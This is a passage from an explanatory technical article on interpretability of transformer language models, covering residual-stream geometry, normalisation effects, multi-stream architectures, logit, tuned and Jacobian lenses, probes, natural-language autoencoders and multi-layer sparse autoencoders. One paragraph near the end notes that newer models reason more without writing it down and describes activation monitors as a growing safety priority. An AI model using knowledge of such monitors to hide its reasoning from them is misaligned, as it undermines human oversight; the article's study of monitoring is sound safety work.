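This is true as algebra, but it leaves out that only skip connections keep earlier updates in the sum. Without them, B would receive only A's output, (0, 1, 0), and add nothing, because the original first coordinate would be gone. A would have to copy that coordinate into its own output to preserve it. Virtual weights between distant layers would also lose their meaning, because a layer would never receive the vectors written several layers earlier. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) call direct transmission through skip connections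 identity mapping and consider it important for stable training in large models.

The reply shows that each write contributes directly, but not that its effect is predictable, which is what Hewitt questions. Skip connections guarantee the term v in the steering equation, but they don't limit the changes that follow it. Hewitt thinks skip connections probably make it easier for a network to learn functions in which additive changes work well, and he objects only to assuming this in advance. The logit lens and similar methods therefore need evidence from trained models.

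One part of his case depends on the type of model. He writes an MLP as:

MLP(x) = Norm(W₂ σ(W₁x))

Here σ is the nonlinear function and the normalisation comes last. On this basis he argues that even the write isn't a linear combination of the vectors that the neurons contribute. But in a pre-norm transformer the normalisation comes first:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ Norm(x))

If a transformer adds an MLP's output to the residual stream without normalising it first, that output is exactly a sum of one fixed vector per neuron, weighted by the neuron's activity, plus a constant if the MLP has one. Hewitt's point applies to designs that normalise the output before adding it. In both designs, the neurons' activity still depends nonlinearly on the state, so his main objection holds.

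### One scale factor for every write

Virtual weights leave out the normalisation applied to the state before every read. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned vector.

Three of the steps are harmless. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation that removes one direction from the space. The learned multiplication and addition are also the same for every input, so Elhage and colleagues fold all three steps into the matrix that follows. Models may not need these steps. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model whose normalisation only rescales the vector and multiplies it by a single learned number, and it performed as well as the original.

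Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the divisor depends on the whole state, so every write affects how strongly later layers read every other write. Suppose normalisation scales vectors to length 1, and the state contains only 3 units along the direction for "Warsaw", so the reading for "Warsaw" is 1. If a layer adds 4 units at right angles to that direction, the state's length grows to 5 and the reading falls to 0.6, even though the state still contains 3 units along the "Warsaw" direction.

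When a layer reads the residual stream, normalisation divides every earlier write by the same number, so the writes' relative sizes are still meaningful at that read. Comparing across reads is harder because the divisor can change. Elhage and colleagues couldn't easily compare the importance of paths that pass through different layers. They suggest training transformers with batch normalisation, whose divisor is fixed after training and can therefore be folded completely into the adjacent weights.

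The divisor also tends to grow with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (StefanHex and TurnTrout, 2023) measured the length of the state in a range of language models. In GPT-2 XL it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, to nearly five times its starting length. At that rate, a write that no later layer changes would lose half its normalised strength in about 16 layers. To produce this growth, each layer's attention and MLP outputs must together be at least 4.5% as long as the state, and they can be much longer if they partly cancel or point in new directions.

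StefanHex and TurnTrout suggest that models drown out old features because erasing them is difficult. Suppose a feature has length 2 in a state of length 10, and length 4 in another state of length 20. After normalisation the two look the same, so a layer adds the same write to both. If it writes −2 along the feature's direction, it erases the feature in the first state but only halves it in the second. Making each write slightly larger than the last avoids this problem. In GPT-2 XL this growth seems to be built into the weights, since the matrices that attention heads use to write grow at roughly the same rate as the heads' outputs.

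The explanation is tentative, and the state does not always grow steadily. It became shorter in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia. Growth was also irregular at the first token and at padding tokens. The state at these positions is almost the same for every prompt, so a model can learn how much to subtract.

As the residual stream grows in this way, an old write keeps its direction and length in the sum but makes up a smaller share of what each new layer reads. A researcher who compares a feature's strength after layers 10 and 40 will therefore get different answers depending on whether they measure it before or after normalisation.

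### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the state in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate, although the rotation argument in the opening section implies that no single coordinate should be special. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would spread over many coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with states of 1,280 numbers. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had absolute values above 6 somewhere in the test data. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features have no tendency to align with the coordinate axes. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after the states were randomly rotated.

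The finished model doesn't need these axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated the residual stream and adjusted all the matrices to match, and the loss barely changed. They then trained two new models with random rotations built in:

- In one model, the same rotation separated the residual stream from the coordinates in which all the layers compute. The large values disappeared from the residual stream but appeared in the layers' coordinates.
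- In the other, every read and write had a different rotation. The large values nearly disappeared from the layers' coordinates as well.

Both models performed about as well as the original. The large values therefore seem to arise when all layers compute along the same axes during training, although the model can perform well without such values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concluded by elimination that the most likely cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, followed up on this hypothesis and concluded that Adam is the cause. Diego Caples, who wrote about the result, contrasts Adam with plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, but does not explain exactly how Adam aligns features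 with the axes.

Special coordinates are shared, but they don't make the state easier to interpret. They can also make two layers seem to share a format when the layers share only a few large values. For example, if two states have 1,280 entries each, with three entries equal to 20 in both and the other 1,277 set to +1 or −1 at random and independently in each state, their cosine similarity would be about 0.48.

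### Designs with several streams

Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams, usually four. Each sublayer still receives one vector, which it gets by taking a weighted combination of the streams, and it distributes its output over the streams with another set of weights. A third set, the mixer, combines the streams with each other as they pass the sublayer. If the rows of X are the streams, the update is:

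new X = M X + wᵀ F(r X)

Here r holds the reading weights, w the writing weights and M the mixer, and all three can depend on the token.

Old writes then no longer necessarily stay in the sum with a weight of one, because each write goes through every mixer between its layer and the layer that reads it. The mixers only combine streams and never rotate a direction within one, so the old virtual weights still apply, but multiplied by a number that depends on the first layer's writing weights, the mixers in between and the second layer's reading weights. This number can differ from token to token.

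The original design set no upper limit on the number. Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found that the accumulated mixers in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixer's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Mixing then averages the streams, so it cannot amplify them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the V4 models use this design.

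Averaging can still spread a write widely. Suppose a model has two streams, and each mixer keeps 90% of a stream in place and moves 10% to the other. After ten mixers, about 55% of a write to one stream would remain there. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much mixing occurs in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. Most of the mixing was in the first 22 layers. Removing the mixing from those layers raised perplexity by 41%, while removing it from the other 21 raised perplexity by 1.9%.

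When Zhao and colleagues also replaced each early mixer with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by 0.2%. Researchers could therefore probably trace writes through the model approximately, using one fixed mixer per sublayer. The reading and writing weights were also fairly stable, with most tokens in a text using the same main stream at a given sublayer.

Decoding the state is a bigger problem, because there are now four vectors to choose from, one per stream. They were far from being copies, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer. A typical sublayer mainly used about two streams. The first half of the network read mostly from streams 0 and 1, and the second half from streams 2 and 3. At 38% of sublayers, the main stream for reading differed from the main stream for writing. A decoder that followed one stream through the network would therefore miss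 much of what the layers were using.

Even streams that look similar may not have the same function. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with mHC, set two streams to zero at a time, then restored one to see how much of the damage it repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage on average. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, although the two streams were fairly similar. The model was weak and passed a test of whether it knew the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so these differences between streams may not carry over to larger models.

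### Letting each layer choose among earlier writes

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, made a more radical change. Their motivation was the growth of the state with depth, which dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, a layer doesn't receive the running total. It receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as:

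aₗ = αₗ,₀v₀ + αₗ,₁v₁ + … + αₗ,ₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the embedding and the other v's are the earlier outputs. Each layer has a learned query vector. The model compares this vector with a normalised copy of each earlier output and turns the results into weights α that sum to one, as ordinary attention does with token positions. The weights vary with the input because the outputs do, even though the queries are the same for every input.

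With this design, later layers no longer all read the same state. Layer 20 might give a high weight to something that layer 5 wrote, layer 21 might ignore it, and layer 22 might use it again. In an ordinary residual stream, a layer that erases a feature erases it for every later layer, but here the original write remains available. A researcher can still decode the input to layer 21, but that input may omit information that layer 22 will use.

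Virtual weights can still be computed, but the product of a write matrix and a read matrix now has to be multiplied by the corresponding α. If a researcher freezes the α values from one run, the input to each layer is again a fixed linear combination of earlier writes. Elhage and colleagues used the same method for attention between tokens. In both cases, the method doesn't explain why the model produced those weights.

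Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models divide their layers into blocks, add up the outputs within each block as usual, and let later layers weight the block totals separately. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, reports about eight blocks in the large experiments. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of four layers, or eight sublayers. Each block total is the sum of its eight sublayers' outputs, and later blocks can scale that total but cannot scale one of the eight outputs separately.

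## Decoding the state after each layer

Most language models still have one residual stream, and nothing in its design forces a direction to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Researchers can check how far a trained model shares coordinates by decoding. They take the state after a middle layer, turn it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and see whether the ranking makes sense. A method that does this is a *lens*, and the three best-known lenses have the same form:

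lensₗ(xₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Mₗxₗ + bₗ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the model's final normalisation, and the matrix Mₗ and vector bₗ correct for depth. The logit lens makes no correction, the tuned lens learns one by training, and the Jacobian lens calculates one from the model's derivatives.

### The logit lens

The logit lens sets Mₗ to the identity matrix and bₗ to zero, so it decodes the state as it is. Since the final state equals xₗ plus all later updates, this amounts to replacing every later update with zero.

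nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, while the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers the top tokens were often nonsense, or words with little more than the right part of speech. Plausible guesses followed. After "GPT-3, an" the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "aut" it showed "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The guesses did not always move towards the truth: after "model with 175", "million" gave way to a comma, although the abstract has "billion". In most cases the model's eventual top token already ranked high by the middle layers, and the remaining layers mainly reordered the leading candidates. Iterative refinement predicts this pattern.

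A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and still be unreadable with the lens, for instance if it rotated the state in every layer. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. One is the skip path, which makes an unchanged state the default. The other is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights during training. One weight of 10 adds 100 to this sum, while ten weights of 1 add only 10, so training favours spreading a change over many layers. Weight decay explains why the state changes gradually, but not why its coordinates stay fixed, because small rotations add up over many layers.

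The first layer changed the decoded distribution abruptly, not gradually. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding the embedding returns the input token. After one layer, that token was no longer ranked first, and the decoded distribution looked far more like the final output than the input. nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately and works on predictions from then on. But in a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", a rare word that the lens ranked low until the last few layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept the first "plasma" in some form.

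Readers of the post found part of the answer in the way nostalgebraist had measured the change. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

KL divergence changes when p and q are swapped, so it is not a true distance. It becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to a token that p favours. The decoded embedding puts nearly all its probability on the input token, so the divergence is very large whenever p favours a different token. Suppose the final layer gives 90% to a token to which the decoded embedding gives one in a billion. That token alone contributes about 27 bits. If the first layer spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the contribution would fall to about 14 bits, even though an even spread favours no token over any other.

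In an addendum, nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead. The jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. The input token lost its place at the top of the ranking but did not vanish from the state, and often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first "plasma" was especially well preserved.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked much worse on other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, its top tokens made no sense before layer 21, even in a version that runs the state through the model's last layer before decoding it. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. Nora Belrose and colleagues describe these failures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

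They also found that the predictions decoded from intermediate layers are biased. If the layers refine one unbiased estimate, each token's average probability should be the same at every layer. Greff and colleagues had set a similar condition for the features of image networks. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distributions at most layers differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final distributions of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

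Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. Later updates may not average to zero. If later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can come to rely on it, and a lens that leaves it out will be wrong everywhere. Adding a learned vector bₗ corrects this. The directions that stand for features may also change, or a few coordinates with very large values may appear partway through the network. A learned matrix Aₗ can correct for both. The tuned lens therefore sets Mₗ = Aₗ and trains Aₗ and bₗ for each layer to minimise

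D(final prediction ‖ lens prediction),

averaged over about 65 million tokens of text. Training starts from the identity matrix, which is the logit lens. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model doesn't know.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in all the model families tested. It also gave sensible readings in the layers of GPT-Neo where the logit lens had failed.

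The learned corrections can also be used to measure representational drift. Belrose and colleagues applied the correction for one layer of Pythia 12B to the others. Nearby layers could usually share a correction with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss tended to be larger when the covariance matrices of the two layers' states were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Two outlying coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the covariances. Without them, the matrices gradually became less similar with depth, as one would expect if each layer turned the state's directions slightly.

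However, covariance can change without any change of coordinates. Suppose that at two different layers, the horizontal axis represents the country and the vertical axis represents the language. At the earlier layer, the variance is 9 for country and 1 for language, and at the later layer these numbers are reversed. The similarity measure that Belrose and colleagues use would be only 0.22, although each axis still represents the same thing. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect a change in what the state contains. This is consistent with companion work summarised in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that MLP neurons write in an approximately fixed basis across layers.

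The training objective also limits what the tuned lens can show. The lens is trained only to predict the model's final output, so it may leave out information that doesn't help with that prediction. It may also replace an intermediate result with the answer that follows from it. In GPT-2 Medium, the state contained "Poland" after layer 18, and "Warsaw" appeared only after layer 19. A matrix that turned country directions into capital directions would improve the prediction at layer 18, so a tuned lens could show "Warsaw" before the model had computed it. A single matrix can make this kind of conversion. Hernandez and colleagues derived matrices for particular relations, such as one that produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis".

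### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. The paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses cause and effect rather than correlation. It measures which words would become more likely, at this position or a later one, if the state changed slightly.

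Suppose we add a small vector δ to the state after layer l at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position t and at later positions. To a first approximation, the shift at position t′ is:

change in x_final,t′ ≈ (∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t) · δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which entry i of the final state changes when entry j of the earlier state changes. If only two layers remain, and G₁ and G₂ are the Jacobians of their updates, the chain rule gives the following for a single position:

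(I + G₂)(I + G₁) = I + G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁

The identity matrix I represents the skip path, the only term that the logit lens keeps. The other terms represent effects that reach the final state through later layers. When t′ is later than t, there is no I term, because only attention moves information between positions. This is why the J-lens could decode "Texas" at "Dallas" much earlier than the logit lens could.

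A Jacobian describes the model's behaviour on one prompt, and it can do so very accurately. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) treats each layer as a nearly exact linear system for a given input, using a modified "detached" Jacobian. But a matrix for one prompt mixes two things: what a direction generally disposes the model to say, and what it happens to do in that sentence. Gurnee and colleagues isolate the general part by averaging over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

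Jₗ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂xₗ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

The J-lens sets Mₗ = Jₗ and bₗ = 0. Because Jₗ is an average over contexts, the lens can miss effects that cancel out. If a direction makes "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens will miss it even though it changes the probability of "bank" in every context.

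Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". They applied the lens at the token "ook". The top tokens included "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in deeper layers. In the last few layers they changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write. Since the calculation never influenced the copied text, training a lens to predict the next token would not have taught it to show the calculation.

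### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues report depth as a percentage, from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92%, it showed persistent, abstract content. After that, it mainly showed the next token.

The band structure also appears in the lens's own directions. The product W_U Jₗ has one row for each vocabulary token, which is the direction along which the lens measures that token at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the similarity between every pair of token directions at each layer, then compared these similarities across layers. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. In some models the transitions were more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers made them look sharper than they were.

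The middle block shows that the words keep the same relations to each other, but it doesn't prove that the layers share coordinates. Rotating all of a layer's directions together leaves every similarity between them unchanged, so two layers can have identical tables while "Texas" points in a different direction in each. The lens still needs a separate matrix for each layer.

Several other statistics change at about the same depths. At around 38% depth, the readings begin to concentrate on a few tokens, and neighbouring positions begin to share the same top token. In the last few layers, neighbouring positions share a top token less often, while the readings' agreement with the model's next token rises steeply.

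All of these statistics come from the lens itself, so its own flaws could have produced the bands. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that could locate a transition without it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

They varied α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states for pure B and pure A. In early layers, the state moved along the line roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other at some value of α. This shows the depth at which the model settles on one country, but earlier layers could still hold readable content.

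Even in the middle band, the lens's top words capture little of the state. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of a few of the lens's directions with positive weights, typically about 25. These directions accounted for at most 10% of the state's variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

### The unreadable first third

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the noise in early layers. The lens may miss content that is present, or the early states may contain no content that meets three conditions at once: a linear decoder could find it, the model could put it into words, and it affects the model's output.

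*R-lens* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, presents evidence for the first explanation. To compute a Jacobian for an early layer, researchers work backwards from the final state through every layer in between, and errors can build up. The R-lens changes the rules of this backward calculation without changing what the model does. It treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and an MLP's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed factor.

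SiLU, a common nonlinear function, multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1. At z = −1 the factor is 0.269, so the output is −0.269. The second rule holds this factor fixed, so multiplying z by it reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary derivative also includes the change in the factor, so it is 0.072 here, and multiplying z by the derivative gives −0.072. The derivative is correct for tiny changes in z, but a lens applies its matrix to the entire state.

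With these rules, many concepts became readable much earlier. At "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan", in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", "Italy" ranked first around layer 5 with the R-lens, while it ranked below 1,000 with the J-lens.

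A further experiment removed the direction for the intermediate word from the state in 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's. The exceptions were two smaller models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. So at least some early content was present and affected the answer.

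The post concludes that the second explanation is clearly false. That is fair if the explanation is that early layers contain nothing to read, but the results don't remove the difference between early and middle layers. Reading "Japan" at "sushi" shows an association with a single word, whereas the content that Gurnee and colleagues found in the middle band persists across positions and often depends on the whole context. The R-lens also had no advantage in the smallest models, and its largest advantage was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In Qwen3.6-27B, the R-lens directions still formed two or three bands.

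The depth at which the J-lens starts to work also depends on the model and the task. In the Gemma-3-4B experiment on US states, it started to work about a fifth of the way through the model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 reports that the averaging is also at fault, because some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's "J++ lens" groups similar states, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. It also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It still uses one matrix per layer, so better readings of early layers did not require a more complicated decoder.

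### Tests on open models

Anthropic invited outside researchers, including Neel Nanda, to comment on the J-lens paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the paper's key claims and reports that his group replicated the core ones on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)", for example for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. He also distinguishes the content the model can reason with from the directions the lens identifies, which researchers hope will approximate that content. A word missing from the lens's list may therefore still be available to the model.

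Results on small models are mixed. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters and found that the J-lens made answers and intermediate concepts readable earlier and in more layers than the logit lens did. The improvement was mostly in the middle of the network. Neither lens revealed much about rhymes, or about concepts that a passage only hinted at.

On GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, the method it was meant to improve on. *J-Lens* (2026), a post by a self-described beginner, compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The logit lens was also better at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task that should have favored the J-lens.

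The author calculated the Jacobians from at most 150 texts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but going from 30 to 150 made little difference. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average helped much more, which fits the later finding about noisy positions. It improved the J-lens's median rank in early layers from about 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did better. GPT-2 may be an unusually easy case for the logit lens, since Belrose and colleagues single it out as a model on which the method works reasonably well.

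The post also shows that a lens can score well without decoding anything from the state. GPT-2's decoder has a built-in bias toward common tokens, which are often correct. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the correct token a median rank of 43, which worsened to 910 after the author subtracted this bias. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobians, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries belonged to coordinates with unusually large values. Smoothly improving ranks are therefore weak evidence that a lens works unless someone also checks the top tokens.

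### Decodable but unused

Probes are decoders too. A linear probe for layer l has the form:

p(label) = softmax(Pₗxₗ + cₗ)

The matrix Pₗ has one row per label. Training on labelled examples lets a probe find properties that no single token names, but the probe can also learn things that the model never computed. If ten athletes' names produce ten linearly independent states, a linear probe can assign any labels to them without error, even random ones. High accuracy would show only that the states differ. The R-lens post used probes that told ten concepts apart to estimate how early a lens could succeed, and it rightly treats the result as a crude bound.

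Later layers may not use a property even when the state contains it. If a feature lies at right angles to all of the directions that later layers read, a probe can recover it perfectly, but removing it won't change the model's output. Belrose and colleagues checked the tuned lens for this problem by finding the directions that affected the lens most and removing them from the model's states. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output as well, which suggests that the lens mostly relies on features that the model uses. A single reading can still reflect a feature that the model doesn't use, as "Texas" at the end of the Dallas prompt showed.

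Whether the model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues split the average direction for a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part made up of J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped that item for another along one part or the other, with changes of equal size. Swapping along the J-lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, so about 93% of the concept's representation had little effect on which item the model named.

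However, the model also uses information that the J-lens cannot show. When it continued a story set in the past, it chose suitable words, but "past" appeared in the J-lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. When they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. The J-lens therefore seems to show information that the model needs for reporting and multi-step reasoning, but to miss much of what it uses for routine text processing.

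### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of tokens cannot express a thought such as "the user is probably a nurse", so some decoders write sentences instead. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's states, using states paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such labels. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a state into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a state:

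x → text → x̂

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what a state encodes, so researchers cannot check a description directly. They instead treat a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

This objective does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

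An NLA can capture more of a state than the J-lens, but it is trained to reconstruct the state, not the model's output. It therefore has to describe whatever makes up a large part of the state, whether or not later layers use it, and a small component that decides the answer may contribute little to the reconstruction score. The verbaliser also has the model's full knowledge, so it could write "Texas" when the state it is given encodes only "Dallas". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their main examples with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

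On December 3, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully decomposing networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey argues that monitors which inspect a model's internal activations have therefore become more urgent, but says the work includes improving and evaluating them as well as deploying them.

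## Tracking features from layer to layer with sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can find features that don't correspond to any single vocabulary token, so they can test more broadly than lenses whether layers share coordinates. If layers edit one state in a common format, a feature that one layer writes should keep the same direction until a later layer removes it. A dictionary entry that detects the feature should therefore become active at one layer and stay active through many later layers.

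### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes this hard to test, because two SAEs have different dictionaries and there is no list of which entries correspond. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the states from all layers instead. If x is the state at one token position after any layer, the SAE computes:

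h = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x − b))

x̂ = W_dec h + b

The first matrix gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of the 32 matching directions. The SAE gets no information about which layer a state came from, so an entry that is active at layers 3 and 9 responds to the same direction at both.

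Lawson and colleagues trained such SAEs for five Pythia models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the state has dimensions, or 32,768 for the smallest Pythia model. The reconstructions missed 8% to 11% of the variance in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama. Lawson and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with separate ones only on three small Pythia models, where it did about as well.

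The researchers expected a dictionary entry to switch on at one layer and stay on at later layers. Across 10 million tokens, most entries were active at many layers, but on the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", most were active at only one.

To measure this, they treated each entry's activity as a probability distribution over layers. For entry j and token t, the probability of layer l is the entry's activity there divided by its total activity over all layers:

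P(l | t, j) = hⱼ(xₜ,ₗ) / Σₗ′ hⱼ(xₜ,ₗ′)

The variance of this distribution is zero if the entry is active at only one layer. Suppose an entry is active only at layer 3 for half of its tokens and only at layer 9 for the other half. The variance of the layer number is 9 across all tokens but 0 for any single token. If the entry instead switched on at layer 3 for every token and stayed equally active through layer 9, the variance would be 4 both across all tokens and for any single token.

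The real entries were much closer to the first pattern. The variance for a typical entry across tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all entries combined, so most entries were not tied to a particular depth. The variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance across tokens. Lawson and colleagues describe this gap as about two orders of magnitude, though these percentages correspond to a factor of 10 to 100. The percentages are also consistent with entries being active at a few neighbouring layers for each token. An entry active at three neighbouring layers for each token would have a variance of 0.67 per token, which is only 7% of 9.

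In larger Pythia models, entries were generally spread over more of the network, and neighbouring states were more alike. But when Lawson and colleagues counted the layers at which an entry was active for more than 10,000 tokens, they found no clear trend with model size.

### Why entries switch off

Lawson and colleagues mainly blame representational drift, which would make one entry stop detecting a feature and another take over. But steady drift would also tie each entry to the layers where its direction had the right meaning, whatever the token. Instead, the same entry was active at different layers for different tokens, which drift alone doesn't easily explain.

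Two further checks give drift only modest support. If features' directions changed gradually across layers, the dictionary might contain near-copies of the same direction for different layers. Lawson and colleagues compared all pairs of entries and found few with high similarity, far fewer than in an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies. This check would miss larger changes in direction between layers. For three Pythia models, they also applied the tuned lens's corrections to the states before training the dictionaries. Activity for a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, as expected if drift were part of the cause, but the overall pattern remained. This doesn't rule out drift either, since the tuned lens may not align features that are irrelevant to the model's output.

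A second possibility is that the content itself changes. Early states mostly represent the current token and its position, while later ones represent more of the context, which attention has brought in. Features would then switch off because layers had removed or replaced them, even if every direction kept its meaning.

The limit of 32 active entries could also produce the pattern. A feature that ranks 30th at one layer becomes inactive once three stronger ones appear, although the state still contains it. The SAE also rescales every state to a standard size, so earlier writes score lower as the state grows, just as they fade under the model's own normalisation. Lawson and colleagues tried limits from 16 to 512, and a typical entry was active at more layers under higher limits, up to a point. They counted layers across the whole sample of tokens, so the result doesn't show whether an entry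 stays active across more layers for a single token.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the simplest prediction, that a feature keeps the same direction through most of the network. But it can't distinguish features that have changed direction from features that have disappeared or become relatively weak.

### Matching the features of separate dictionaries

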